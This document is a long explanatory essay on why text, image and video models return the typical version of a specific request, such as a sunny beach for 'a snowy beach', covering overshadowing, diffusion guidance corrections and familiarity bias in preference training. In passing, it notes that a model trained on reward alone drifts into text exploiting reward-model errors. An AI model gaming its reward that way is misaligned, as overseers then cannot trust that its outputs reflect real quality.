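# When AI Models Replace a Specific Request with Its Most Typical Neighbor

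## What it means to get the typical case instead of the one requested

Generative models produce text, images or video from a written request. When a user asks for something particular, the model sometimes produces a more familiar thing of the same general kind. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, gave a video model called Mochi the prompt "a snowy beach with waves" and got a sunny beach. It had sand and sea and lacked only the snow, which was the element that set the request apart.

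The same thing happens in prose, where it is harder to see. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write like, for instance, "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". Its materials include a decoy sentence about sleeves, written by a language model to sit beside real text from an 1871 Philadelphia ladies' magazine. The decoy describes a graceful sleeve that is fairly close at the shoulder, widens toward the elbow and ends in a frill of lace. The real text is more specific, listing blue pique, a gored skirt, white linen braid, nainsook and Valenciennes lace. The decoy names no material except lace and doesn't name the type of sleeve. In an informal trial, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to explain what gave the sentence away. It answered, in part, that the sleeve was "the average of two decades rather than either".

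Most readers would probably accept the decoy as Victorian, but the request was much narrower. As Underwood and colleagues point out, people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people in 2026 do.

A *specific request* describes one variant of a kind of thing, such as a snowy beach rather than just a beach. The variant's *typical neighbor* is the most common thing that shares most of its features, which for a snowy beach is a tropical beach. A *distinguishing detail* is a feature that the variant has and its typical neighbor lacks, such as snow. *Substitution* happens when a model returns the typical neighbor instead without saying so, and *fidelity* is the extent to which an output has the requested variant's distinguishing details.

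A distinguishing detail can be an opinion. One question in *Chronologic* is about how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the answer should fit a history that the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu published in 1922. Basu credits Indians, who had set up the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute, while a British government report of 1882 credits Macaulay. An answer could match the style of the period flawlessly and still miss Basu's opinion.

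The missing snow in the beach example is also easier to notice than the missing nainsook in the magazine example. The request mentions snow, so anyone can see that it was left out. Nainsook is only implied by "fashion writer in the 1870s", so a user who has never heard of it will not miss it.

### What substitution is not

Fact-checking can expose a court case or book that a model made up, but it is a poor way to catch a substitution, because the substituted output usually describes something real, such as a tropical beach. The two faults can overlap, though, and a sleeve whose style belongs to neither of two decades is arguably a small invention.

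Refusals and answers with a warning attached differ from substitution because the user knows about the problem. If a model wrote the sleeve sentence and added that it had no period vocabulary to draw on, fidelity would be just as low, but this would not count as substitution, which by definition happens without telling the user. Declining is sometimes the right answer. Underwood and colleagues include a question about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, to be answered from the point of view of a 1924 radio handbook. The antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information".

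When a user leaves details open, the model has to fill them in. A request for "a beach", for example, doesn't specify the weather. People fill in details like this all the time. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example of someone mentioning a bird in the yard. The listener pictures something like a robin, not a turkey. Palm trees are a reasonable detail to add to "a beach", but adding them to "a snowy beach" substitutes a typical beach for the one requested. The difference between filling in and substituting is less clear for the fashion writer. The request doesn't specify which fabrics to mention, but it does seem to require some.

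Substitution is also easy to confuse with *homogenization*, in which outputs become more alike. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compares the words that people and models give in response to a cue word. People averaged 38.4 on its measure of variety, compared with 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4 for versions of the models Mistral, Llama and Qwen. The less varied models generally gave more typical associations, but nobody in that experiment had requested an unusual one, so this was not substitution. Each fault can occur without the other. A model that answered "a snowy beach" with a hundred different tropical beaches would be substituting, while one that gave the same snowy beach a hundred times would only be homogenizing.

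### Robins and penguins

The idea that a category has a typical case comes from psychology. Eleanor Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) summed up a decade of experiments that challenged the view, held in much earlier thought, that category membership is all or nothing. Rosch defined a category's *prototypes* as its clearest cases, based on people's judgments of how good an example each member is. People agree surprisingly well on these judgments, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. A robin, for instance, is considered a much better example of a bird than a penguin is. The difference shows up in English, where one can say that a penguin is technically a bird, but it would be odd to say so of a robin.

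Typicality affects nearly everything psychologists measure about categories. People are faster to confirm that a typical member belongs to a category, children learn typical members earlier, and adults asked to list members tend to name typical ones first. Typicality also affects which words fit in a sentence. In a sentence about twenty or so birds that perch on the telephone wires and twitter in the morning, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ludicrous.

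Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found that the typical member of a category is the one with the most in common with the other members. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 things, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. They weighted each attribute from 1 to 20 by the number of things in the category that had it, then scored each thing by adding up the weights of its attributes. These scores correlated strongly with earlier ratings of typicality. Four of the categories had only one attribute that all twenty members shared, and the other two had none. In further experiments, they found that the typical member also has the least in common with members of other categories.

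This is why the output is so much less faithful to the request when a model substitutes the typical case. The typical case consists largely of features that other members of the category share, such as the sand and the sleeve, and lacks distinguishing details such as the snow and the nainsook.

Typical and common are not quite the same, however. Rosch and Mervis's ranking puts the telephone last of twenty items of furniture, though telephones were common in 1975. The typical neighbor, as defined above, depends on how common a case is, because that is what training data supplies. The most common case will usually also be the most typical. Rosch also warned that "the prototype" is a "convenient grammatical fiction" and not a theory of how minds process categories. Likewise, calling a model's output prototypical describes the output without explaining its cause.

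What counts as typical also depends on context. People name different animals when asked for a typical African animal and a typical American pet. A request sets a context in the same way. "An American fashion writer in the 1870s" names a small category with its own typical members, and a faithful answer could be entirely typical of that category. In substitution, the model instead gives an answer typical of a wider category.

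Language models have learned some of this structure, though how much varies by language. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the typicality of members of eight categories from 1 to 10, then compared the resulting order with human data. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.69 in English, 0.74 in French, 0.46 in German and 0.44 in Spanish. It was only 0.17 in Portuguese, where the human data came from children. For comparison, they cite an average of 0.29 for word2vec, an early method of turning words into lists of numbers.

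*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the lists of numbers that represent words inside more than 40 models. Groupings based on these numbers matched human categories well above chance. But an item's closeness to its category's name correlated only weakly with how typical people judged the item to be, below 0.2 for most models. This weak correlation need not conflict with accurate typicality ratings. A model can rate robins correctly because people have written a great deal about robins, even if its numbers for "robin" are not especially close to those for "bird". Substitution is a fault in a model's outputs, so ratings are also more relevant to it than these internal numbers are.

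*Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) examined six models. Each model was given a list of items from a category, such as birds, and then judged whether a particular item was on the list. When the item was absent, Mistral and SOLAR assigned a lower probability to "absent" the more typical the item was of its category. The other four models showed no significant correlation. None of these experiments tested whether a model asked for an untypical item returns a typical one, so they make substitution plausible without measuring it.

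### Where an output comes from

A generative model does not look its answer up. It defines a conditional probability distribution, written p(output | request), which gives every possible output a probability in light of the request, and the program draws a sample from it. A language model builds the sample out of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a request r and a text of n tokens,

p(x₁, …, xₙ | r) = p(x₁ | r) × p(x₂ | r, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | r, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

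Small biases toward common words compound over a text. Suppose a fashion column needs ten period terms to match the request, and the model gives each correct term a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones are correct. The probability that all ten appear is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

Diffusion models, which make images and video, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, using the request to guide each step. They also sample from p(output | request). Kang and Zwicker define their target as the probability that a sample from this distribution has every element of the request, such as both snow and a beach. No formula gives that probability, so they estimate it by generating videos and judging them.

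Bayes' rule shows what a rare request is up against:

p(output | request) ∝ p(output) × p(request | output).

The first factor is how common the output is, and the second is how well the request describes it. When a collection has a thousand tropical beaches for every snowy one, a snowy beach is the more likely output only if the model treats the words "a snowy beach" as more than a thousand times as likely to be used for a snowy beach as for a tropical one. A person would put that ratio far higher, but a model that has only loosely associated the word "snowy" with snow may not.

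These probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model to predict a very large collection of text or images, and the result is a *base model*. A base language model continues text and does not reliably do what a user requests. Talkie-1930, a model trained only on text from before 1930, exists both as a base model and in a version tuned to follow instructions. When Underwood and colleagues asked both to write passages, the tuned version scored 32.9 out of 100 and the base model scored 12.6.

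*Post-training* is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Some of it consists of practice on sample requests with good answers. Another part, *preference training*, relies on comparisons: raters see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. In RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these picks to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any output a score s. A standard assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring output a to output b depends only on the difference in score:

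P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

Developers then adjust the main model so its outputs score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

In pretraining data, a few things appear millions of times, while very many others, the *long tail*, appear only rarely. Specific requests often fall in the long tail, either because the thing itself is rare, like the vocabulary of dressmakers in 1871, or because its familiar parts are rarely combined. *RADIANCE* (2026), which deals with images, counts a concept as rare when its probability in the training data is close to zero, and mentions a dolphin with thorns. A model may have been trained on many pictures of dolphins and many of thorns, but almost none with both. The snowy beach is probably a milder case of this.

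People disagree about why substitution happens, and the sleeve sentence has several possible explanations. The model may never have learned what dressmakers called things. Or it may have learned the names but used the vaguer phrase because modern descriptions of old clothes far outnumbered the old ones in its training data. Preference training could have had the same effect if raters liked the sentence that read easily and couldn't check the fabrics. Some would call the sentence a sensible guess, since many people who request an 1870s fashion column want some period flavor and would have to look up half the words in a real one. Others would call it a specification failure, meaning a fault in the goal itself, because nobody had stated or rewarded fidelity to the particular request. Several of these can be true at once. A developer who wants the model to use period fabric names like "nainsook"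 has to work out which matters most, because adding old magazines to the training data will not help much if the raters keep choosing the vaguer sentence.

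## The view that common patterns crowd out rare ones

The simplest explanation of substitution is that typical cases are more common in the training data. Sunny beaches, for example, far outnumber snowy ones, and on this view that is enough to pull a model toward the sunny beach, even if developers write perfect instructions and reward exactly the right outputs.

A good test of this view would be to train a model only on true statements, with no post-training, and check whether it still gives the common answer to an uncommon question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, and the language models often gave the common answer.

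### Overshadowing in text

They call the effect *knowledge overshadowing*. Suppose one group of training sentences, A, shares some tokens, X, with a smaller group, B. Each sentence in A also has distinguishing tokens a and leads to the answer Y_A, while each sentence in B has distinguishing tokens b and leads to Y_B. Overshadowing happens when a prompt contains b and the model answers Y_A anyway.

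Their opening example is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with Kim Jong Un, a politician. This is roughly the answer one would expect without the distinguishing word, "singer", because Kim is the most famous person in North Korea.

To measure the effect, they compare two probabilities:

RR = p(Y_A | X, a)

HR = p(Y_A | X, b)

R = HR / RR

The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer, Y_A, when it is correct. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often the model gives Y_A when the correct answer is Y_B. The relative hallucination rate, R, is HR divided by RR, which adjusts for how well the model learned the common answer. For example, if a model gives Y_A on 90 percent of the prompts that call for it and on 45 percent of the prompts that call for Y_B, R is 0.5. An R of 0 would mean that the distinguishing tokens always prevent the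 common answer, and an R of 1 would mean that they don't affect how often the model gives it.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at what raises R. One candidate is relative popularity, P, the number of sentences in group A divided by the number in group B. Another is model size, S, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The third is relative length:

L = (length of X + length of b) / length of b

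In the North Korea prompt, the shared part "A famous … in North Korea is" has six tokens and "singer" has one, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7.

Nobody can count every way that real text expresses a fact, so they built sentences out of randomly chosen tokens and trained models on these from scratch, with P and L as high as 100. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

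R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The Greek letters and the quantities marked c are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to R. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1, so a request doesn't have to be extremely rare to be at risk. The formulas are best read as a description of the range tested, since they would make R negative whenever P was below P_c.

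The length term implies that a single unusual word should be more likely to get lost in a long prompt than in a short one. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, and it gave a 0 percent chance of finding the cat alive. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, with the cat still dead, the answer was 50 percent. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates the prediction well because the long version differs from the famous thought experiment only in the word "dead".

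The surprising term is size, because it implies that bigger models overshadow more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bigger models are better at compressing their training data, and that compression merges rare facts into common patterns. However, the largest model they trained had 13 billion parameters. For larger models they have only isolated examples, like the cat, so it is an open question whether the trend continues.

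Random tokens are also very different from English. To test something closer to it, they fine-tuned existing models on made-up facts about subjects such as dates, places and the order of events, then used the law they had fitted to random tokens to predict how often the models would go wrong. The predictions had an average relative error of 8 percent. That's impressive, though the made-up facts came in neat ratios that real training data doesn't have.

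For real data, they used OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. When asked for famous homosexual marriages, it listed Barack and Michelle Obama, among others. The training text mentioned the common kind of marriage 15,446 times and the requested kind 4,045 times, a ratio of less than four to one. When asked who was *not* a physicist known for relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein, and there the ratio was only 1.6 to one. These failures are hand-picked, and there is no matching list of requests at the same ratios that succeeded. But they do suggest that failure depends on how common a thing is relative to its competitor and not on how rare it is in absolute terms, since the marriage request failed despite more than 4,000 mentions of the requested kind.

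If the distinguishing word has little effect on the output, one remedy is to amplify whatever effect it has. The method they propose, CoDA, runs the model on the full prompt and again with the overshadowed word masked, then scores each candidate next token y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | masked prompt).

A token that is likely only because of the shared words scores about zero, while one that depends on the distinguishing word scores higher. One test asks for a quotation that begins "Actions speak louder than" and ends in the word "thoughts" instead of the familiar "words". On proverbs like this, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small Meta model, from 28.8 to 41.9 percent without retraining, though most answers were still wrong. So in some of the original failures, the unusual instruction had influenced the model's predictions, but the familiar wording had outweighed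 it.

### Probable answers to a mechanical task

An older experiment found the same effect in a task with only one correct answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Accuracy was 51 percent when the decoded text was a probable English sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. The procedure is identical in both cases, so the probability of the answer should not affect accuracy. McCoy and colleagues argued that it does because pretraining teaches a model to predict probable text.

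Those numbers are out of date. In a follow-up later in 2024, the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92 percent for the most probable sentences down to 47 percent for the least probable. It also did much better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, and it tended to need fewer reasoning tokens when the task or the answer was probable. Reasoning therefore raised accuracy a great deal at both ends but did not close the gap. These gains also cast doubt on a simple reading of the size term, which suggests that newer models must overshadow more.

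### Default completion in images and video

At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model's network looks at the noisy picture and predicts which part of it is noise. Developers make the prompt count for more with a technique called *classifier-free guidance*. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and another with a blank prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two:

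prediction = ε(blank) + w × [ε(prompt) − ε(blank)]

Here ε is the network's noise prediction and w is a number greater than 1. Raising w may not restore snow that a model leaves out, because the difference in brackets combines "snowy" and "beach", and w multiplies all of it. If the prediction for "a snowy beach" already leans toward sunshine and sand, a larger w pushes it further in that direction.

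Kang and Zwicker call the lean *default completion bias*, and their method tries to identify it and take it out. First, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt with the rare element replaced by its most common counterpart. "A snowy beach with waves" becomes "a tropical beach with waves", and "a lighthouse located in a grassy meadow" becomes "a lighthouse on a rocky coast". The network then makes predictions at every step for the blank prompt, the original prompt and this relaxed prompt. Write g for the guidance from the original prompt, which is w × [ε(prompt) − ε(blank)], and h for the guidance from the relaxed prompt, calculated the same way with a smaller multiplier. The *drift* is the difference between them:

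a = h − g

It points from where the request is steering the picture to where the common scene would steer it. The last step is a projection, which measures how far g already points along the drift and subtracts that part:

g* = g − λa, where λ = k × max(a · g, 0) / ‖a‖²

The dot product a · g is positive when the guidance points toward the common scene. When it is zero or negative, λ is zero and the guidance stays the same. The number k sets the strength of the correction, and when k is 1, the new guidance g* is at right angles to the drift. Kang and Zwicker apply the correction only between 20 and 80 percent of the way through generation, and increase k over that interval, because the earliest steps determine the layout of the scene and correcting them spoils it.

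They tested this on 400 prompts in eight categories of 50, such as objects in unusual places, unusual times of day and unusual materials. GPT-4o judged from frames of each video whether the scene had collapsed into the common version. This happened in 47 percent of videos from Mochi alone and 31 percent with the correction. They also tried using the relaxed prompt as a *negative prompt*, the standard way to specify what a picture should not contain. That lowered the rate only to 44 percent and produced some nearly black frames, presumably because steering away from "a tropical beach" also steers away from beaches.

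The most direct support for the view comes from a comparison they make along the way. Given only the relaxed prompt, Mochi produced much the same sunny beach as it did when the prompt mentioned snow, so the word "snowy" had little effect, like "singer" in the North Korea prompt. But the comparison covers only three prompts, judged by eye, and one is a loose match. Mochi produced a glowing sphere for "a glowing clay pot" and a dimly lit clay pot for the relaxed prompt.

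The failures that remained after the correction also complicate the idea of a single default, because blocking one common scene often led the model to produce a different wrong scene. Kang and Zwicker regenerated the videos that had failed and examined the 72 that failed again. Of these, 42 did not show the common scene that GPT-4o had named. They compared 29 of those 42 with Mochi's uncorrected output, and none matched that either.

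Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o both wrote the relaxed prompts and judged the videos, so its biases about what is usual affect the results twice. Kang and Zwicker leave validation by human judges to future work. They also measured the correction only on Mochi. Without any correction, HunyuanVideo collapsed on 37.5 percent of the prompts and CogVideoX on 52 percent, which suggests that the bias is widespread. But it also means that switching from Mochi to HunyuanVideo would give more than half the improvement that the correction did.

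### Help from a common neighbor

Other researchers improve rare images by moving *toward* something common. In *Rare-to-Frequent*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the image model Stable Diffusion 3 to generate flower-patterned animals of many species. The rarer the animal was in a large public collection of captioned images, the worse the results were, as the skewed-data view predicts. They then used the prompt "a flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps before switching to the rare animal. The model draws flower-patterned bears easily, as teddy bears, and starting with them made its images of the rare animals much better.

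Their full method, R2F, has a language model find the rare combination in a prompt and suggest a common one with the same attribute. A hairy frog might become a hairy animal. The image model alternates between the rare and the common prompt in the early steps, then uses only the original prompt. The language model also chooses when to stop alternating, from a tenth to four-fifths of the way through, and picks later stops for attributes that depend on fine detail.

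Park and colleagues explain why this works with a toy model in which each picture is a point on a plane, with one axis for the attribute ("furry") and the other for the object ("frog" or "dog"). The true pictures of furry frogs form a round cloud with a spread of 1. The model has learned the center of that cloud correctly, but from so few examples that its own cloud has a spread of 20 along the "furry" axis. Its cloud for furry dogs is accurate and sits 10 units away. The model's furry frogs are 19 units from the true ones by the 2-Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of the distance between two clouds. If the program instead mixes the directions in which the two prompts push the picture, with a weight of 0.8 on the frog and 0.2 on the dog, the distance falls to about 2.3. The dog prompt greatly reduces the spread along the "furry" axis while shifting the pictures only slightly toward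 dogs.

On these numbers, the furry dogs are only 10 units from the true furry frogs, closer than the model's own attempt. Their theorem guarantees an improvement only when the model's uncertainty is at least about this large. When a model has learned very little about a rare thing, the thing's typical neighbor can be the better approximation if only average closeness counts, which is probably not the case for someone who wanted a frog.

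Both kinds of remedy give the distinguishing detail more weight relative to everything around it, but they steer in opposite directions because their common prompts keep different things. Kang and Zwicker strengthen the snow by steering away from a relaxed prompt that keeps the beach but drops the snow. Park and colleagues' common prompt keeps the flower pattern and changes the animal, so steering toward it strengthens the pattern. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) strengthen the detail most directly, in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*. They take the prediction for "a hairy octopus", subtract the prediction for "an octopus", and add a multiple of the difference to the ordinary guidance. CoDA does something similar with words. Jiang, Wang and colleagues also point out that R2F can distort shapes because it borrows from a neighbor. A prompt about a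 bearded person helps with the beard on "a bearded apple" but also adds other human features.

These methods have greatly raised scores on RareBench, a set of prompts for rare combinations that Park and colleagues wrote. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *ADAPT* that Stable Diffusion 3 averages 61.5 out of 100, R2F raises this to 75.7, and their own successor to R2F reaches 83.1. GPT-4o again assigned the scores. ADAPT decides when to switch prompts by monitoring the image model's attention to each word, whereas R2F relies on GPT-4o, whose answers vary somewhat. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) likewise moves gradually from a frequent prompt to the rare one. None of these methods retrains the image model, so the model evidently learned in pretraining much of what the rare pictures required.

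### The typical case is partly an ideal

So far, the competing pattern has been the most common one. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue that frequency is only part of the explanation. They find that the examples a model produces have a descriptive part, which reflects what is statistically normal, and a prescriptive part, which reflects what is good. Psychologists had already found the same mixture in people's judgments of what is normal.

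The clearest demonstration is in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group that tested only GPT-4. The researchers invented a hobby, "glubbing", and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of a hundred imaginary people, drawn from a bell curve centered on 45. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave high grades to long hours, while another gave high grades to short hours. GPT-4's estimates of the average stayed close to the true one in both versions. But when the researchers asked for the first number that came to mind, the answers averaged 46.7 hours when long hours earned high grades and 36.5 when short hours did. The answers didn't shift significantly when the grades were random or absent. Since the prompt supplied all the data, a skewed record of glubbing can't explain the difference.

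In another experiment, GPT-4 rated short descriptions of things such as high-school teachers and cars for how average, ideal and prototypical each was. In 39 of 46 cases, the prototypicality rating was on the ideal side of the average rating. This is suggestive, but one of the questions behind the prototypicality rating was whether the description was a "good example", which may invite a judgment of quality.

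A third experiment in the same paper provides much weaker evidence. GPT-4 named a spontaneous number for each of 36 everyday quantities, and 24 answers were on the ideal side of the average. But most answers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day. A habit of naming small numbers would look like a preference for the ideal whenever the ideal is lower than the average, as it is for lies, parking tickets and most of the other items.

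*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the group's own summary, reports the same drift toward the ideal throughout a much broader study of 500 concepts and 15 models. The drift was stronger in larger models and in models trained with RLHF or instruction tuning.

A tropical beach in perfect weather is probably closer to an ideal beach than an average one, since many beaches are gray, cold or covered in seaweed. A defender of the skewed-data view can reply that people mostly photograph and upload beaches on nice days, so the ideal beach is also the most common one in the training data. That may well be true, and the view would then hold for beaches as long as "common" means common in the data rather than in the world. But this reply doesn't explain glubbing, or why post-training would strengthen the drift. The group says it has separated the possible sources of these ideals only coarsely.

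### Rare requests that succeed

Imbalance doesn't seem to fully explain substitution, because many rare requests succeed. Mochi avoided the common version in 53 percent of Kang and Zwicker's videos with no help. Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, found that an image model can draw a rare concept correctly if one uses a few reference pictures to choose the starting noise. They attribute the failures partly to unbalanced training data, which seems about right.

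Part of the answer is that imbalance changes the odds but doesn't determine the outcome. If a model has a 30 percent chance of producing a snowy beach, some starting points will lead to one. This reply is fair but not enough on its own, because it is compatible with any result. To be useful, the view should let us predict which rare requests will fail.

Rarity predicts collapse when everything else stays the same, as with the flower-patterned animals, but it predicts less well across different kinds of request. A kitchen in the middle of a highway is surely rarer than an ice sculpture melting in a snowy field. Yet Mochi collapsed on only 32 percent of the prompts in the kitchen's category and on 72 percent of those in the sculpture's category.

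The length term from the overshadowing law offers a possible explanation. In "a melting ice sculpture in a snowy field", one word out of eight is unusual, so L is 8. In "a kitchen in the middle of a highway", six words out of eight are unusual, so L is about 1.3. Most of the other categories fit roughly. Prompts about unusual sizes and misplaced objects, which tend to describe the unusual part in a whole phrase, failed 36 and 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the category that includes "a glowing clay pot". Unusually empty scenes fit less well, because they failed 44 percent of the time even though only a word or two makes them unusual. This is a pattern in a few sample prompts, not a test, and it could have a simpler cause. A judge looking at a handful of frames would almost certainly notice a missing highway but might easily overlook a little melting.

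Kang and Zwicker's own measurements don't explain which requests fail either. They recorded how much the guidance from the original prompt disagreed with the guidance from the relaxed prompt, and the disagreement was nearly the same for videos that succeeded as for prompts that had failed.

The experiments with random tokens show that skewed data is enough to produce substitution, because nothing else in those models could have caused it. They can't show that skewed data is the only cause in the assistants people use, which have had much further training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines models that stand in for survey respondents and finds that they can describe how a population's answers should vary but fail to reproduce that variety when they answer one at a time. It attributes the failure to instruction-following post-training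 rather than to the pretraining data.

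## The view that training on human preferences rewards the typical answer

The second view of substitution is that preference training causes it. A model may learn to produce snowy beaches in pretraining, then stop producing them because the people who compare outputs tend to pick the familiar one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied knowledge overshadowing, make the fullest case for this view in *Verbalized Sampling*. They study *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps giving the same answer to an open request, such as the same coffee joke five times in a row, so their argument needs a few extra steps before it applies to substitution.

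### A taste for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people come to like what they meet often, and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues infer that raters will favor conventional answers even when these are no more useful. They call this *typicality bias*, and they write the reward for an output y to a request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

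Here r_true is how useful the output really is, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the request. The middle term represents familiarity using π_ref(y | x), the probability that the base model gives the output, on the reasoning that a model trained on vast amounts of text gives conventional text a high probability. The strength of the bias is α, which would be 0 for unbiased raters.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that a base model gave a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra typicality multiplied a response's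 odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, the estimate fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

Typical responses did better, but bias may not explain all of the difference. Correctness is only one part of usefulness, and a clear, well-organized answer could be both more probable and more helpful. The regression also doesn't adjust for length, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that length systematically distorts human preferences. If longer answers also tend to be more predictable per token, part of α reflects a preference for length.

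A second test in the same paper has a similar weakness. Five base models with no preference training gave the preferred response a higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. But better responses may also be more probable, and in one of the four datasets GPT-4 chose the preferred responses.

### How training magnifies the bias

Developers don't train a model on reward alone, because it would drift into whatever strange text exploits the reward model's errors. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which here is the base model:

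maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r] is the average reward of the model's outputs. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities, π, have moved from the reference model's, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much that movement costs. This problem has a known exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The next step is to put the biased reward into this formula. The noise is the same for every output, so it cancels. The familiarity term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already there gives

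π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising two probabilities to a power greater than 1 increases the ratio of the larger to the smaller. If raters find two outputs equally useful, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their probabilities differ only through π_ref^γ. The trained model therefore favors the more typical output more strongly than the base model did. Raters might never notice their preference for familiar text, because it matters most when they have no other reason to choose.

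A made-up example, which is not in the paper, shows what this could mean for a specific request. Suppose that a base model asked for a snowy beach favors a tropical one by 9 to 1. After training, the snowy beach is as likely as the tropical one only if its advantage in true reward is

βγ ln 9 = (α + β) ln 9

With β = 0.1, the snowy beach needs an advantage of 0.22 if raters are unbiased and 1.47 if α is 0.57. Under the standard assumption about how scores relate to choices, unbiased raters would pick the snowy beach 55 percent of the time at an advantage of 0.22 and 81 percent of the time at 1.47. Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, because the bias term, α ln 9, stays at 1.25.

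These numbers are only an illustration. The HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, and the real effect could be much smaller. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability *per token*, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole output, and the two are the same only when the output is a single token. If the bias works per token, the effective α for a 100-token output would be just 0.0057, and the snowy beach would need an advantage of 0.23, hardly more than with unbiased raters. If raters saw no difference at all, the base model's ratio of 9 to 1 would become about 10 to 1 with this smaller α, compared with about 2.5 million to 1 with the original α.

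### Details that raters cannot see

Raters can reward snow, which is easy to see, but they can't reward nainsook if they have never heard of it. The faithful fashion column then has an advantage of zero, when it would need 0.22 even with unbiased raters. Raters may also mark the column down for being hard to read.

However, π_ref(y | x) is the probability of an output *given the request*. If the base model has learned that fashion writers in the 1870s wrote about nainsook, the faithful column is the probable one, and the formula predicts that training will make it more probable. Taken literally, the formula implies that typicality bias only magnifies a tendency the base model already has, and that something else, such as skewed data, must create that tendency. But raters judge familiarity by their own reading, and nainsook is unfamiliar to most of them whatever the request says, so the formula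 probably understates the problem for requests outside their knowledge.

The best evidence on how much a rater's expertise matters comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). In the study, 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, and three AI models wrote short excerpts in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives odds ratios for the excerpts that models wrote from instructions and a few examples. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human writer's excerpt.

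| Readers | Faithful to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| 28 MFA-trained readers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 516 college-educated general readers | 1.06 | 1.82 |

The general readers had no overall preference on style and barely agreed with one another about it. Their agreement was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the MFA-trained readers. A reward model trained on the general readers' style judgments would learn almost nothing about fidelity, and one trained on their quality judgments would learn to favor the excerpts that the experts found less faithful.

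The reasons readers gave also fit the typicality account. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found that lay judges mostly cited flow, organization and clarity, often saying a text was easier to follow. Experts cited narrative voice, imagery and syntax, which are closer to what makes one author's style differ from another's.

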